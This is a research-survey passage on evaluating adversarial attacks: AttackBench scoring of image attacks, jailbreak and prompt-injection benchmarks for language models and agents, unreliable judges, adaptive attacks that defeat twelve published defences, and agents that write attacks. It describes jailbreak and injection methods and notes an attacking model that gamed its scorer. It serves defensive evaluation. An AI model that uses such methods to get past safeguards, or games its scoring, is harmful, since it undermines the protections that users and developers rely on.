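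Cinà and colleagues run fixed-budget attacks such as PGD ten times per image with different values of ε, because these attacks do not look for the smallest change. Under ℓ∞ the search starts at 1/255. It doubles ε after each failure, or halves it after each success, until it has one value that works and one that does not, then repeatedly tries the midpoint. If an attack needs at least 4.7/255 to fool the model on an image, it fails at 1, 2 and 4, succeeds at 8, 6 and 5, fails at 4.5, succeeds at 4.75, and fails at 4.625 and 4.6875. The result is 4.75/255. The ten runs share 2,000 passes, so each run of PGD gets about 100 steps.

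The attacks otherwise keep their default settings. The main exception is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Cinà and colleagues shortened because its usual 10,000 steps would not fit.

### From a curve to a score

For each image, an attack produces one number, the size of the smallest change that fooled the model. From these numbers AttackBench draws a curve of robust accuracy ρ(ε) against ε. The curve starts at the accuracy on unaltered images, ρ₀, and a better attack makes it fall faster. The area under the curve is

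A = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀

An image that needs a change of size d counts as correctly classified for every ε below d, so it adds d to the area before averaging. A is therefore the average size of the change the attack needed, with images the model already gets wrong counted as zero and each image's value capped at ε₀.

The comparison is with a combined attack that takes, for each image, the smallest change that any implementation found. ε₀ is the point at which this combined attack has fooled the model on every image. The optimality score is

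(ρ₀ · ε₀ − A of the tested attack) / (ρ₀ · ε₀ − A of the combined attack)

The product ρ₀ · ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. Suppose accuracy on unaltered images is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.1, so this area is 0.09. If the area is 0.03 for the combined attack and 0.045 for the tested attack, the score is (0.09 − 0.045) / (0.09 − 0.03) = 0.75, or 75%. On average, the tested attack needed changes 50% larger than those of the combined attack.

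The hardest image strongly affects this score because it sets ε₀. If one very hard image raised ε₀ to 0.2 and left both areas almost unchanged, the box would grow to 0.18 and the score would rise to 0.135 / 0.15 = 90%, although neither attack had improved. The score can rank attacks on one network, but a score of 90% on one network and 75% on another does not show that the attack works better on the first.

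Cinà and colleagues call the score for one network local optimality and its average over a dataset's networks global optimality. These were the best global scores:

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks. DDN, for example, shrinks the allowed distance after each success and enlarges it after each failure. APGD, the main attack in AutoAttack, is a fixed-budget attack but matches them once it has the search over ε. No attack scored 100%, so even the best one missed smaller changes that another attack found.

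Cinà and colleagues observe that none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. The attacks also differ in other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that a fixed step size makes an attack weaker. Under ℓ∞ it did little harm, as Foolbox's BIM uses a fixed step size and still scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet.

### One attack, several scores

The undefended CIFAR-10 network has useful gradients, so a low score there points to the attack's code or default settings rather than to a defence. The table compares versions of five attacks on that network under ℓ2, leaving out versions that failed on most images.

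| Attack | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 97.9% (original code) | 95.8% (ART) |
| FMN, a minimum-norm attack | 97.6% (original code) | 66.2% (Foolbox) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0% (AdvLib) | 65.3% (Torchattacks) |
| PGD | 96.1% (ART) | 78.5% (AdvLib) |
| BIM | 97.4% (Foolbox) | 34.2% (ART) |

Cinà and colleagues say that the high-ranking versions often come from AdvLib, Foolbox or the original code. That is true of the overall ranking but is not a safe rule for choosing a library. In this table, ART has the best version of PGD but the worst of BIM, and Foolbox has the best version of BIM but the worst of FMN.

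Some of the differences come from wasted passes. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows the gradient of the difference between two logits. A program can subtract the logits and run one backward pass, or it can run a backward pass for each logit and subtract the gradients, which gives the same direction but takes twice as many backward passes. ART and the original code of FAB use the second method. On the undefended network, ART's Carlini–Wagner attack used about 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes per image, while the version in CleverHans used 1,000 of each and scored 95.5% to ART's 84.8%. Without the cap, the extra passes would have slowed the attack but not weakened it.

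### ART's APGD and its five restarts

The most striking gap is in the ℓ1 results on CIFAR-10, where APGD scored 90.9% in the original code and about 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and found that ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. They concluded that the restarts use up the passes at one value of ε before the search reaches smaller ones. If each of the ten runs is planned for 200 passes and uses all five starting points, it takes 1,000 passes, and the attack reaches the cap after two runs.

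This explanation is plausible but does not fit all the numbers. On the undefended network, ART's APGD scored 12% under ℓ1, but 95.8% under ℓ2 and 93.2% under ℓ∞ with the same five restarts. It also averaged only 1,176 passes in the ℓ1 tests, so it must have stopped short of the cap on many images.

How each version takes a step under ℓ1 may also matter. In its simplest form, an ℓ1 step changes only the one number in the image with the largest gradient. Cinà and colleagues note that this works poorly when pixels must stay within their valid range. The original code's 90.9% is for a special ℓ1 version of APGD, which changes many numbers at once and takes the pixel limits into account. If ART uses a simpler step, that could explain why it did badly only under ℓ1. Rerunning ART's attack with one restart would separate the two explanations.

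We can infer very little from the 26% about how ART would perform with a larger budget. If the restarts cause the gap, raising the cap to 10,000 passes should mostly close it, because each of the five restarts would then get as many passes as the original code's single run. A larger budget might help much less if the step is the cause.

Most evaluators also do not search for the smallest ε. They run the attack once at a fixed budget such as 8/255, where five restarts of 100 steps take about 1,000 passes and fit under AttackBench's cap. Extra restarts can then increase the number of adversarial examples found but cannot reduce it. The default that may have ruined ART's score is therefore sensible for the usual test.

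In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) repeat this comparison to warn readers to audit an attack's code before using it to certify a model. They attribute the 90.9% to AdvLib, but AdvLib's scores on the five networks average about 81%, while the original code's average about 91%.

### The default loss on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the original code's APGD scored only 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97% for AdvLib's version. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses DLR, which does not depend on the scale of the logits.

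The loss can matter this much on a single network, as it did for the defence by Pang and colleagues. But the same default did not hurt the original code on CIFAR-10, where it scored 92.9% under ℓ2 and 97.5% under ℓ∞, both slightly above AdvLib. The original code's ℓ1 version also scored 98% on ImageNet. The paper's table of top attacks confusingly lists the original and AdvLib versions together at 95.9% under ℓ2, as if they gave similar results.

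The losses do differ, but their effect on the ImageNet scores is a guess until someone runs the original code with DLR, which means changing one setting. Even without that test, evaluators can avoid the problem by using AutoAttack, which runs APGD with both losses.

The default number of steps also differs. Torchattacks runs APGD for ten steps by default, whereas AutoAttack runs it for 100. AttackBench sets the number of steps itself, so its scores do not measure how much a user loses by keeping the default of ten.

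### Crashes and silent failures

The AAAI paper announces five programming errors but lists three. The extended version by Cinà and colleagues has two more entries:

- The original code of the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, crashes if it has not found a misclassified starting point for every image.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes. (With labels counted from 0, no valid label should.)
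- Foolbox's FMN crashes under ℓ0 when it projects the image back into the allowed region.
- Torchattacks' FAB crashes under ℓ1 because the code has no case for that norm.
- ART's JSMA has no untargeted version, which is a missing feature rather than an error.

Only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different ε for each image in a batch. The other libraries have to split the batch during the search, which takes longer. In the ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10, Foolbox's BIM and AdvLib's PGD made almost the same number of passes, but BIM took 692 seconds and PGD took 282.

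Torchattacks' APGD failed without crashing. In the CIFAR-10 tests it made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. On the undefended network, it succeeded for 5.2% of images, presumably those that the network gets wrong without any attack. Anyone who looked only at the final accuracy would have concluded that the undefended network was almost perfectly robust.

AttackBench reports the success rate with no limit on the size of the change, which exposes this kind of failure. An attacker who can alter an image without limit can always fool the classifier, so a success rate well below 100% means the attack is faulty, is unsuitable or has run out of passes.

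The optimality score does not reveal this. By definition, an attack that fools the model on no images beyond those it already misclassifies should score 0%, but Torchattacks' APGD scored 66% on the undefended network. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞, it scored 63.2%, the same as ART's Brendel–Bethge attack, and both had a success rate of 7.6%. Torchattacks' FAB crashes under ℓ1, yet it averaged about 58% there and ranked above Foolbox's working PGD, at 55.6%.

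One possible cause is that the scoring code draws the curve of a failed attack as a straight line from the accuracy on unaltered images down to zero at ε₀. In the earlier example, the area under that line is 0.045, so an attack that did nothing would score 75%. Whatever the cause, scores in the middle of the ranking mean little unless the success rate is close to 100%. The best attacks all meet that condition, so the top of the ranking is probably sound.

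### An optimum that depends on the attacks tested

The combined attack is only the best that these implementations achieved together, so a new attack can lower every existing score. If a new attack reduced the combined area in the earlier example from 0.03 to 0.02, the tested attack's score would fall from 75% to 64%, even though its own results had not changed.

On the k-winners-take-all network, the estimated optimum is probably far from the true one. AttackBench includes only attacks that follow gradients, and Square Attack and the smoothed gradient estimates of Tramèr and colleagues had done far better than gradient attacks on networks of this type. AdvLib's APGD scored 95.8% there under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but this means only that it was close to the best of a weak group. The ranking also depends on the choice of networks, since FAB scored more than 96% on the undefended network under ℓ2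 but about 1% on this one.

The cap of 2,000 passes makes the comparison fair, but it is too low to test every defence thoroughly. The attack that broke k-winners-take-all used about a thousand times as many passes. Under the cap, an attack that improves slowly but eventually finds smaller changes will rank below one that improves quickly and then stops.

AttackBench also covers only untargeted attacks on image classifiers. Its models and test images are public, so a developer could tune a new attack to them. Cinà and colleagues suggest checking attacks on hidden images but had not added this check.

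### Fixes and the online leaderboard

In September 2025 Cinà, Rony and Pintor still reported the paper's figures of 20 attacks and 102 implementations on the project's website, which hosts the leaderboard. The leaderboard is meant to grow as people submit results. AttackBench stores the results of earlier attacks, so when someone adds a new attack, it only recalculates the scores and nobody has to rerun the old ones. But if a library fixes its code, AttackBench keeps using the old results until someone runs the new version.

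*AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, presents a newer package that lets users run the same tests on their own models. By June 2026 the package had wrappers for APGD, DeepFool and FAB from Torchattacks and for FMN from Foolbox, four implementations that had each failed in at least one of the original tests. A wrapper lets the package call an attack, but the library's developers may not have corrected the fault. The package marks DeepRobust's DeepFool as not yet functional, and its DeepRobust support works only with Python 3.9.

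The published scores therefore describe library versions from about 2024, and a user in late 2026 should test the installed version. One test is to run the attack on an undefended network with a very large ε, which takes a few minutes. The attack should fool the network on every image. Counting the backward passes would also have exposed the failure of Torchattacks' APGD.

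## Language-model defences: fixed prompt sets and adaptive attackers

AttackBench can compare 102 attack implementations because each one returns an image whose distance from the original is easy to compute. Attacks on language models return text, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between texts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act for the third party.

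Jailbreaks have no counterpart to ε. The model should refuse a harmful request whatever its wording, so the attacker can rewrite it completely or add pages of text. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually limited in where they can write. They may control the body of an email, for example, but not the user's instructions.

### Gradient attacks on text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can raise a pixel from 100 to 102, but it can't make a similarly small change to a token such as "cat". An attacker can still use the gradient to pick promising replacements, but then has to run the model on each candidate to see whether it helps. The best-known attack of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), normally makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of 20 tokens.

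In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) needed 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to produce one test case with GCG, a gradient attack, for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, the benchmark's 400 text-only requests would take five and a half days per model. GCG is also unreliable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve language-model defences, used a gradient attack on only one, and generally recommends attacks that rewrite the text directly.

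### What the shared tools hold fixed

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours that a model should refuse, 110 of which come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods and 33 models through the same procedure, with the same judge for each type of behaviour. They also fixed the length of the model's answers at 512 tokens. Earlier papers had used different lengths, which alone could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked well on all the models.

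For most behaviours, HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to comply, even if the code it writes would not run. The score therefore measures whether the model refuses, and is a poor measure of how much harm its answer could do.

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) fixed 100 harmful behaviours, the judge and the model settings. They left the attack open because they expected different defences to need different attacks. They also added 100 harmless requests on the same topics, which expose a defence that refuses everything. Anyone who submits an attack has to supply the prompts, so others can rerun them.

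In their own test of defences, they replayed prompts made for undefended models, as DEEPSEC had done with images. They noted that this gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. On Vicuna, an open model, a filter that rejects improbable text cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 3%. The same filter cut the success rate of another attack, which combines a hand-tuned prompt with random search, only from 89% to 88%.

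Success rates from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. GCG succeeded on 31.8% of attempts against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in HarmBench, but on only 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their low GCG figures mainly to harder behaviours and a stricter judge. The attack with the hand-tuned prompt reached 90% on the same model, so the 3% reflects GCG's limitations more than Llama 2's robustness.

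*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents, which are models that use tools such as email and online banking. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals from the same setting, giving 629 cases. Ordinary code checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for example by looking for a payment to the wrong account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a judge model because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

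AgentDojo was designed as a framework to which researchers would add adaptive attacks, but many have used only the attacks supplied with it. The benchmark has also grown, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the version number. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 cases.

Toolkits fix much less of the evaluation. *garak* (2024) describes a scanner that sends known attacks to a model and runs detectors on the replies, so that a security team without machine-learning expertise can get a baseline. Two scans are comparable if they use the same version, attacks and detectors, much like two runs of CleverHans. *PyRIT* (2024) describes a set of components from which testers assemble their own attacks.

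| Tool | Requests or tasks | Attacks | Judge | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 behaviours | 18 methods, open to more | Fine-tuned model; text matching for copyright | Differs by method |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful, 100 harmless | Open | General model with a set prompt | Open, with queries reported |
| AgentDojo | 97 tasks, 629 cases | Ready-made templates, open to more | Code that inspects the outcome | Open |
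| garak and PyRIT | User's choice | User's choice | User's choice | User's choice |

### When the judge is wrong

With images, every recorded attack success is real, because the evaluator knows the correct label. A judge model scoring a language model's answers can miss harmful ones, and it can also flag harmless ones, which makes a defence look weaker than it is.

Chao and colleagues measured both errors for six judges on 300 answers that three experts had labelled. If a fraction r of attacks truly succeeds, the judge reports

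r · (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − r) · false positive rate

The last two columns apply this formula to five of the judges.

| Judge | False positives | False negatives | Reported if 10% succeed | Reported if 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of set phrases | 64.2% | 9.1% | 67% | 86% |
| HarmBench's judge | 26.8% | 12.7% | 33% | 75% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 12% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 18% | 75% |
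| Llama-3-70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 20% | 78% |

Even with the best judges, a true attack success rate of 10% would be measured as roughly 20%. False positive rates may be lower in ordinary use, because 100 of the 300 answers were harmless but resembled harmful ones. Error rates also vary with the data. Llama Guard had the fewest false positives here, but in *MultiBreak* (2026), which uses multi-turn conversations, it flagged many harmless answers, far more than a GPT judge did.

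Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four models gave under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four common automated judges did little better than chance. But people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and the result applies only to disputed answers.

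The labels also show how often that first judge was wrong. People rated 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% were false alarms. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its description of the scores fits the counts.)

False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 and an attack collects 1,000 answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. Best-of-N, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate in one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons. It had the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were actually harmful.

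That correction can be too large. If 20% of flagged answers are truly harmful and an attack produces ten flagged answers to one request, the chance that at least one is harmful is 89%, assuming independence. Schwinn and colleagues themselves recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

Adding more judges does not solve the problem, because judges sometimes agree almost unanimously on a wrong verdict. They are also hard to instruct. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety changed. An evaluator can at least check a judge in advance, as *Know Thy Judge* (2025) does, by measuring its errors on answers with known labels, then restyling or editing those answers and measuring again.

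### Twelve defences and attackers who adapted to them

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers had forgotten the lessons of image defences. Researchers had tested most new language-model defences against either a fixed set of old prompts or a generic attack with little computation. The Nasr study, published in October 2025, retested twelve defences with attacks chosen for each one. The attacks came from gradient search, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes changes, and people in a competition. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

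| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95%, over 95%, 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90%, 94%, 90%, 71% |
| Check hidden from the attacker | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95%, over 80% |

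Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they followed each original paper's evaluation as far as possible. They tested RPO and Circuit Breakers on HarmBench requests, and eight others on AgentDojo tasks. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker had substituted for the user's, not a success rate in the usual sense. That accuracy was about as high as for an undefended model.

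They had to check the successful attacks by hand because automated attackers also exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned early to raise its score through a known quirk of language models unrelated to the defence.

Knowing the defence's design made the search attack more effective against MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the actions from the two runs. The attack succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the defence and in 95% with the full design.

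### A zero that the defence did not earn

The study's AgentDojo results cover several defences and models on the same 80 cases and show how a static test can mislead. "Static" is the success rate of one of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, and "adaptive" is the success rate of the search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
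| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A researcher who tested a new defence only on that model could report perfect protection for a defence that did nothing. Similarly, the 1% static success rate that Nasr and colleagues quote for Spotlighting comes from a model already trained to resist injections, on which the attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely changed the static result.

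The table also contradicts one of the study's conclusions, that defences based on added instructions give no more robustness than no defence. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, or from 60 of the 80 cases to about 38. The search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs, so the benefit may be smaller than it looks, but the data do not show that it is zero. PIGuard also lowered the success rate on both models, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

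Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen cases, an injection cannot change such a plan, so the attack would fail automatically. These defences suit fewer tasks, but because the study omits them, it does not show that every known approach fails.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object that the study often relied on people to produce its attacks, which makes it hard to repeat or scale up. They instead use an automated attacker whose only feedback is whether each injection worked. They tested it against ten defences and five models, and in many cases it succeeded far more often than static attacks. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every static attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28% of the time. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call, remained effective.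 Attacks worked best when the user had left the choice of action to the content the agent read, for example by asking it to do whatever an email requests.

The developers of the twelve language-model defences do not seem to have replied publicly, unlike most developers of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the main contributors to the study of these language-model defences, had helped to develop StruQ, which failed in every case tested.

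### People as one of the attacks

Over 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search, using up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people because it pools everyone's attempts but gives the search a single run. If 50 people each had a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 92% of the time. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, while the other two people did worse than the search. Including people in a test is still reasonable, since a real attacker may also be the best of many, and people broke scenarios that the search did not.

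The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The difference probably reflects who submitted and how often they resubmitted small variations of a working prompt, since the rules rewarded shorter prompts.

### Why keep a fixed set

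The simplest reason to use fixed prompts is that they require fewer runs of the agent. Replaying one prompt in each of the 80 AgentDojo cases takes 80 runs, while a search with 800 queries per case can take up to 64,000. Eighty runs are few enough for a developer to repeat after every change to a model.

A fixed set is also better for detecting regressions. If the same prompts succeed more often on a new release than on the old one, with the same judge and settings, the new release handles those prompts worse. With an adaptive attacker, the difference could come from luck in the attacker's search. OpenAI found such regressions in jailbreak resistance before releasing its GPT-6.2 models and changed which high-risk requests the models refuse, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

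A fixed prompt set is no longer useful for comparing releases once models stop failing on it. If none of 100 prompts succeeds, the true success rate for prompts of that kind could still be about 3%, and the next release could be somewhat worse without anyone noticing.

More attack prompts help only if they differ from one another. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one attack tool found 7,132 working injections and another found 4,282. Researchers retrained a small model on each collection. The model trained on the larger collection did worse under new attacks, with up to 19 of 40 tasks hijacked, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers think many of the injections were rewordings of a few tricks. The test was small, but three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern.

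Static and adaptive attacks also need to be compared on the same cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the strongest attack's average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when attackers could adapt. But the static rate was measured on 420 cases and the adaptive rate on 40 that the researchers describe as a vulnerable subset, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

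### System cards and public trackers in 2026

Developers publish safety results for a new model in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns, and prompt injection. It also includes external alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

OpenAI no longer relies on fixed prompt sets alone. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, scoring too high for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI therefore trained a model to attack other models and used the attacks to make its releases more robust. A release trained against this attacker may resist it better than it resists others, so the final test needs a different attacker.

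Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks on 1 December (Gray Swan, 2026). The company uses automated attacks and a community of more than 23,000 human testers, whose discoveries it turns into benchmarks it can run on every model. This keeps the comparison uniform while letting people supply new attacks. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest, which matters because developers are also its customers.

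The tracker's prompt-injection scores measure how often a model is compromised within 15 attacks. The most resistant model was compromised 2.3% of the time and the least resistant 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work on jailbreaks, that success within several attempts describes a persistent attacker better than success on the first. But 15 attempts is still few. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a model compromised 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts would be compromised 71% of the time within 800, the limit that Nasr and colleagues set for their search. Real attempts are not independent, and some scenarios may resist all 800, so the true figure could be much lower, and only a test with 800 attempts could establish it.

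## Can AI agents write the custom attack?

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) presented a tool that automates part of the work. They had noticed that people build most adaptive attacks from the same parts, so a program can search for a combination that works on a new defence. Researchers have since given AI agents the code of a defence and asked them to write the attack.

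### Searching over known parts

The tool makes three kinds of choice:

1. Which attacks to run, and with what settings. There are eight, from FGSM to Square Attack, with optional random starts, restarts and EOT.
2. Which loss to use. The loss can be targeted or untargeted and can use logits or probabilities. The tool can also try to match the logits of a genuine image from another class.
3. What to change in the network while computing the attack. The tool can remove a layer whose input and output have the same size, or apply BPDA to it. The stand-in is either the identity or a small network that the tool trains to imitate the layer.

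The changed network only guides the attack, and the tool tests every finished image on the real defence. Trying several stand-ins can make the attack much stronger. On a model with thermometer encoding, accuracy under a short APGD attack was 18.5% with the identity function as the stand-in and 3.7% with a trained two-layer network. For JPEG compression, the identity function worked best.

To avoid testing every combination on every image, the tool first uses one standard attack to choose the changes to the network. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, the best 16 on 200 images and the best four on 400, and keeps the best one. This takes 11,200 attack runs, compared with 640,000 for trying all 64 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The tool repeats the search twice on the images that are still correctly classified, which gives a sequence of three attacks.

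Yao and colleagues ran their tool on 24 defended models and compared its results with those of AutoAttack, to which they had added BPDA. On ten models, their tool found adversarial examples for an extra 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. On the rest, it did about as well as AutoAttack, usually in less time. It changed the result by less than 0.1 points on five leading RobustBench models, all adversarially trained.

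Some of the gain came from extra computation. On one k-winners-take-all network, accuracy was 64.91% under AutoAttack and 63.56% under the tool with its usual settings. With a limit of 30 seconds per image for each attack, the tool reduced accuracy to 17.70%, but it took 38 hours, compared with under three for AutoAttack.

For three of the defences, there are also results from hand-written attacks:

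| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Hand-written attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, ε = 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |

The hand-written attacks were stronger in all three cases, though the search reached 26.87% on the third defence when it could combine eight attacks instead of three. For k-winners-take-all, Yao and colleagues deliberately removed the smoothed gradient estimate that had broken the defence in 2020 to see whether the other parts could replace it, and those parts nearly could.

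A search of this kind is limited to the parts it is given. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, attacked a defence called AAA, which alters a model's output scores to mislead attackers who see only those scores. In some ranges, the loss that the attacker sees rises when the true loss falls. Their attack reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, and it reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%. The idea is simple, but Yao and colleagues list no part that does this.

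### AutoAE: building the suite automatically

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated the narrower task of choosing which attacks belong in a suite and how many steps each should run. Their program, AutoAE, repeatedly adds the attack that fools the most additional images per step.

Suppose attack A fools 30 of 100 images in 10 steps and 40 in 50 steps, while attack B fools 45 in 50 steps. AutoAE first adds A with 10 steps, which fools three images per step. If B fools 20 of the images A missed, it adds 0.4 images per step. Running A for 50 steps would add ten images, or 0.2 per step, so AutoAE adds B next.

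An attack never adds more successes to a larger suite than to a smaller one contained in it. Liu, Peng and Tang use this to prove that the suite's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible rate for the same total number of steps. The guarantee applies only to the defence and images used to build the suite.

AutoAE built one attack suite for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The suites were then run unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defences. They matched or beat the existing ensembles, including AutoAttack, on all but one defence and set a new best known figure for 29. AutoAE therefore automates the design of a fixed suite, but in this test it did not adapt the attack to each defence.

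### Starting from the paper and the code

A human attacker usually starts with a paper and a folder of research code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents can write a custom attack from the same materials. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had co-written the 2020 paper that ruled this out.

The benchmark has 75 defences. To find real ones, Carlini and colleagues filtered 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code, but could run the code from only 46 papers. These papers supply 51 of the defences. The other 24 come from a Google self-study course that rewrites published defences in simple code.

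An agent may receive the paper, the code, a working forward pass, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. The agent breaks the defence if the defence's robust accuracy is below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

This criterion makes a perfect score unlikely. The five adversarially trained models in Yao and colleagues' test kept 57% to 63% accuracy under attack, well over half their accuracy on unaltered images. AutoAdvExBench contains several defences of this type, and if their robustness is real, no attacker can meet the criterion for breaking them.

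The first two rows below come from the March 2025 version, and the other two from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at ICML that July.

| Agent | Teaching-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

(The March paper is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counting six broken real defences in the text and nine in a figure.)

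### Why research code is harder

Carlini and colleagues divided the attack into four steps. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a forward pass working for 31, made 22 differentiable, and ran successful FGSM attacks on 13 and PGD attacks on 11. Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the agent had tried to compute a gradient.

Many defences change their inputs with complicated Python code that is hard to rewrite as operations on arrays of numbers. The agent also failed on some randomised defences that it had converted correctly, because the outputs differed slightly from run to run and it did not recognise that the conversions were correct. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that this old version does not have.

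Known attack ideas helped little when the code would not run. AutoAttack had reduced the Max-Mahalanobis defence's robust accuracy to 0% without any tailoring, yet the March results list no agent with a working attack on it.

The agents also never found the right fix for obfuscated gradients, which usually require a custom attack. One agent wrote a substitute gradient that just returned the sum of the input pixels. Many of the successes were therefore probably ordinary PGD that the agent had connected to an unfamiliar model. That is still an adaptive attack, and it saves a person a lot of tedious work.

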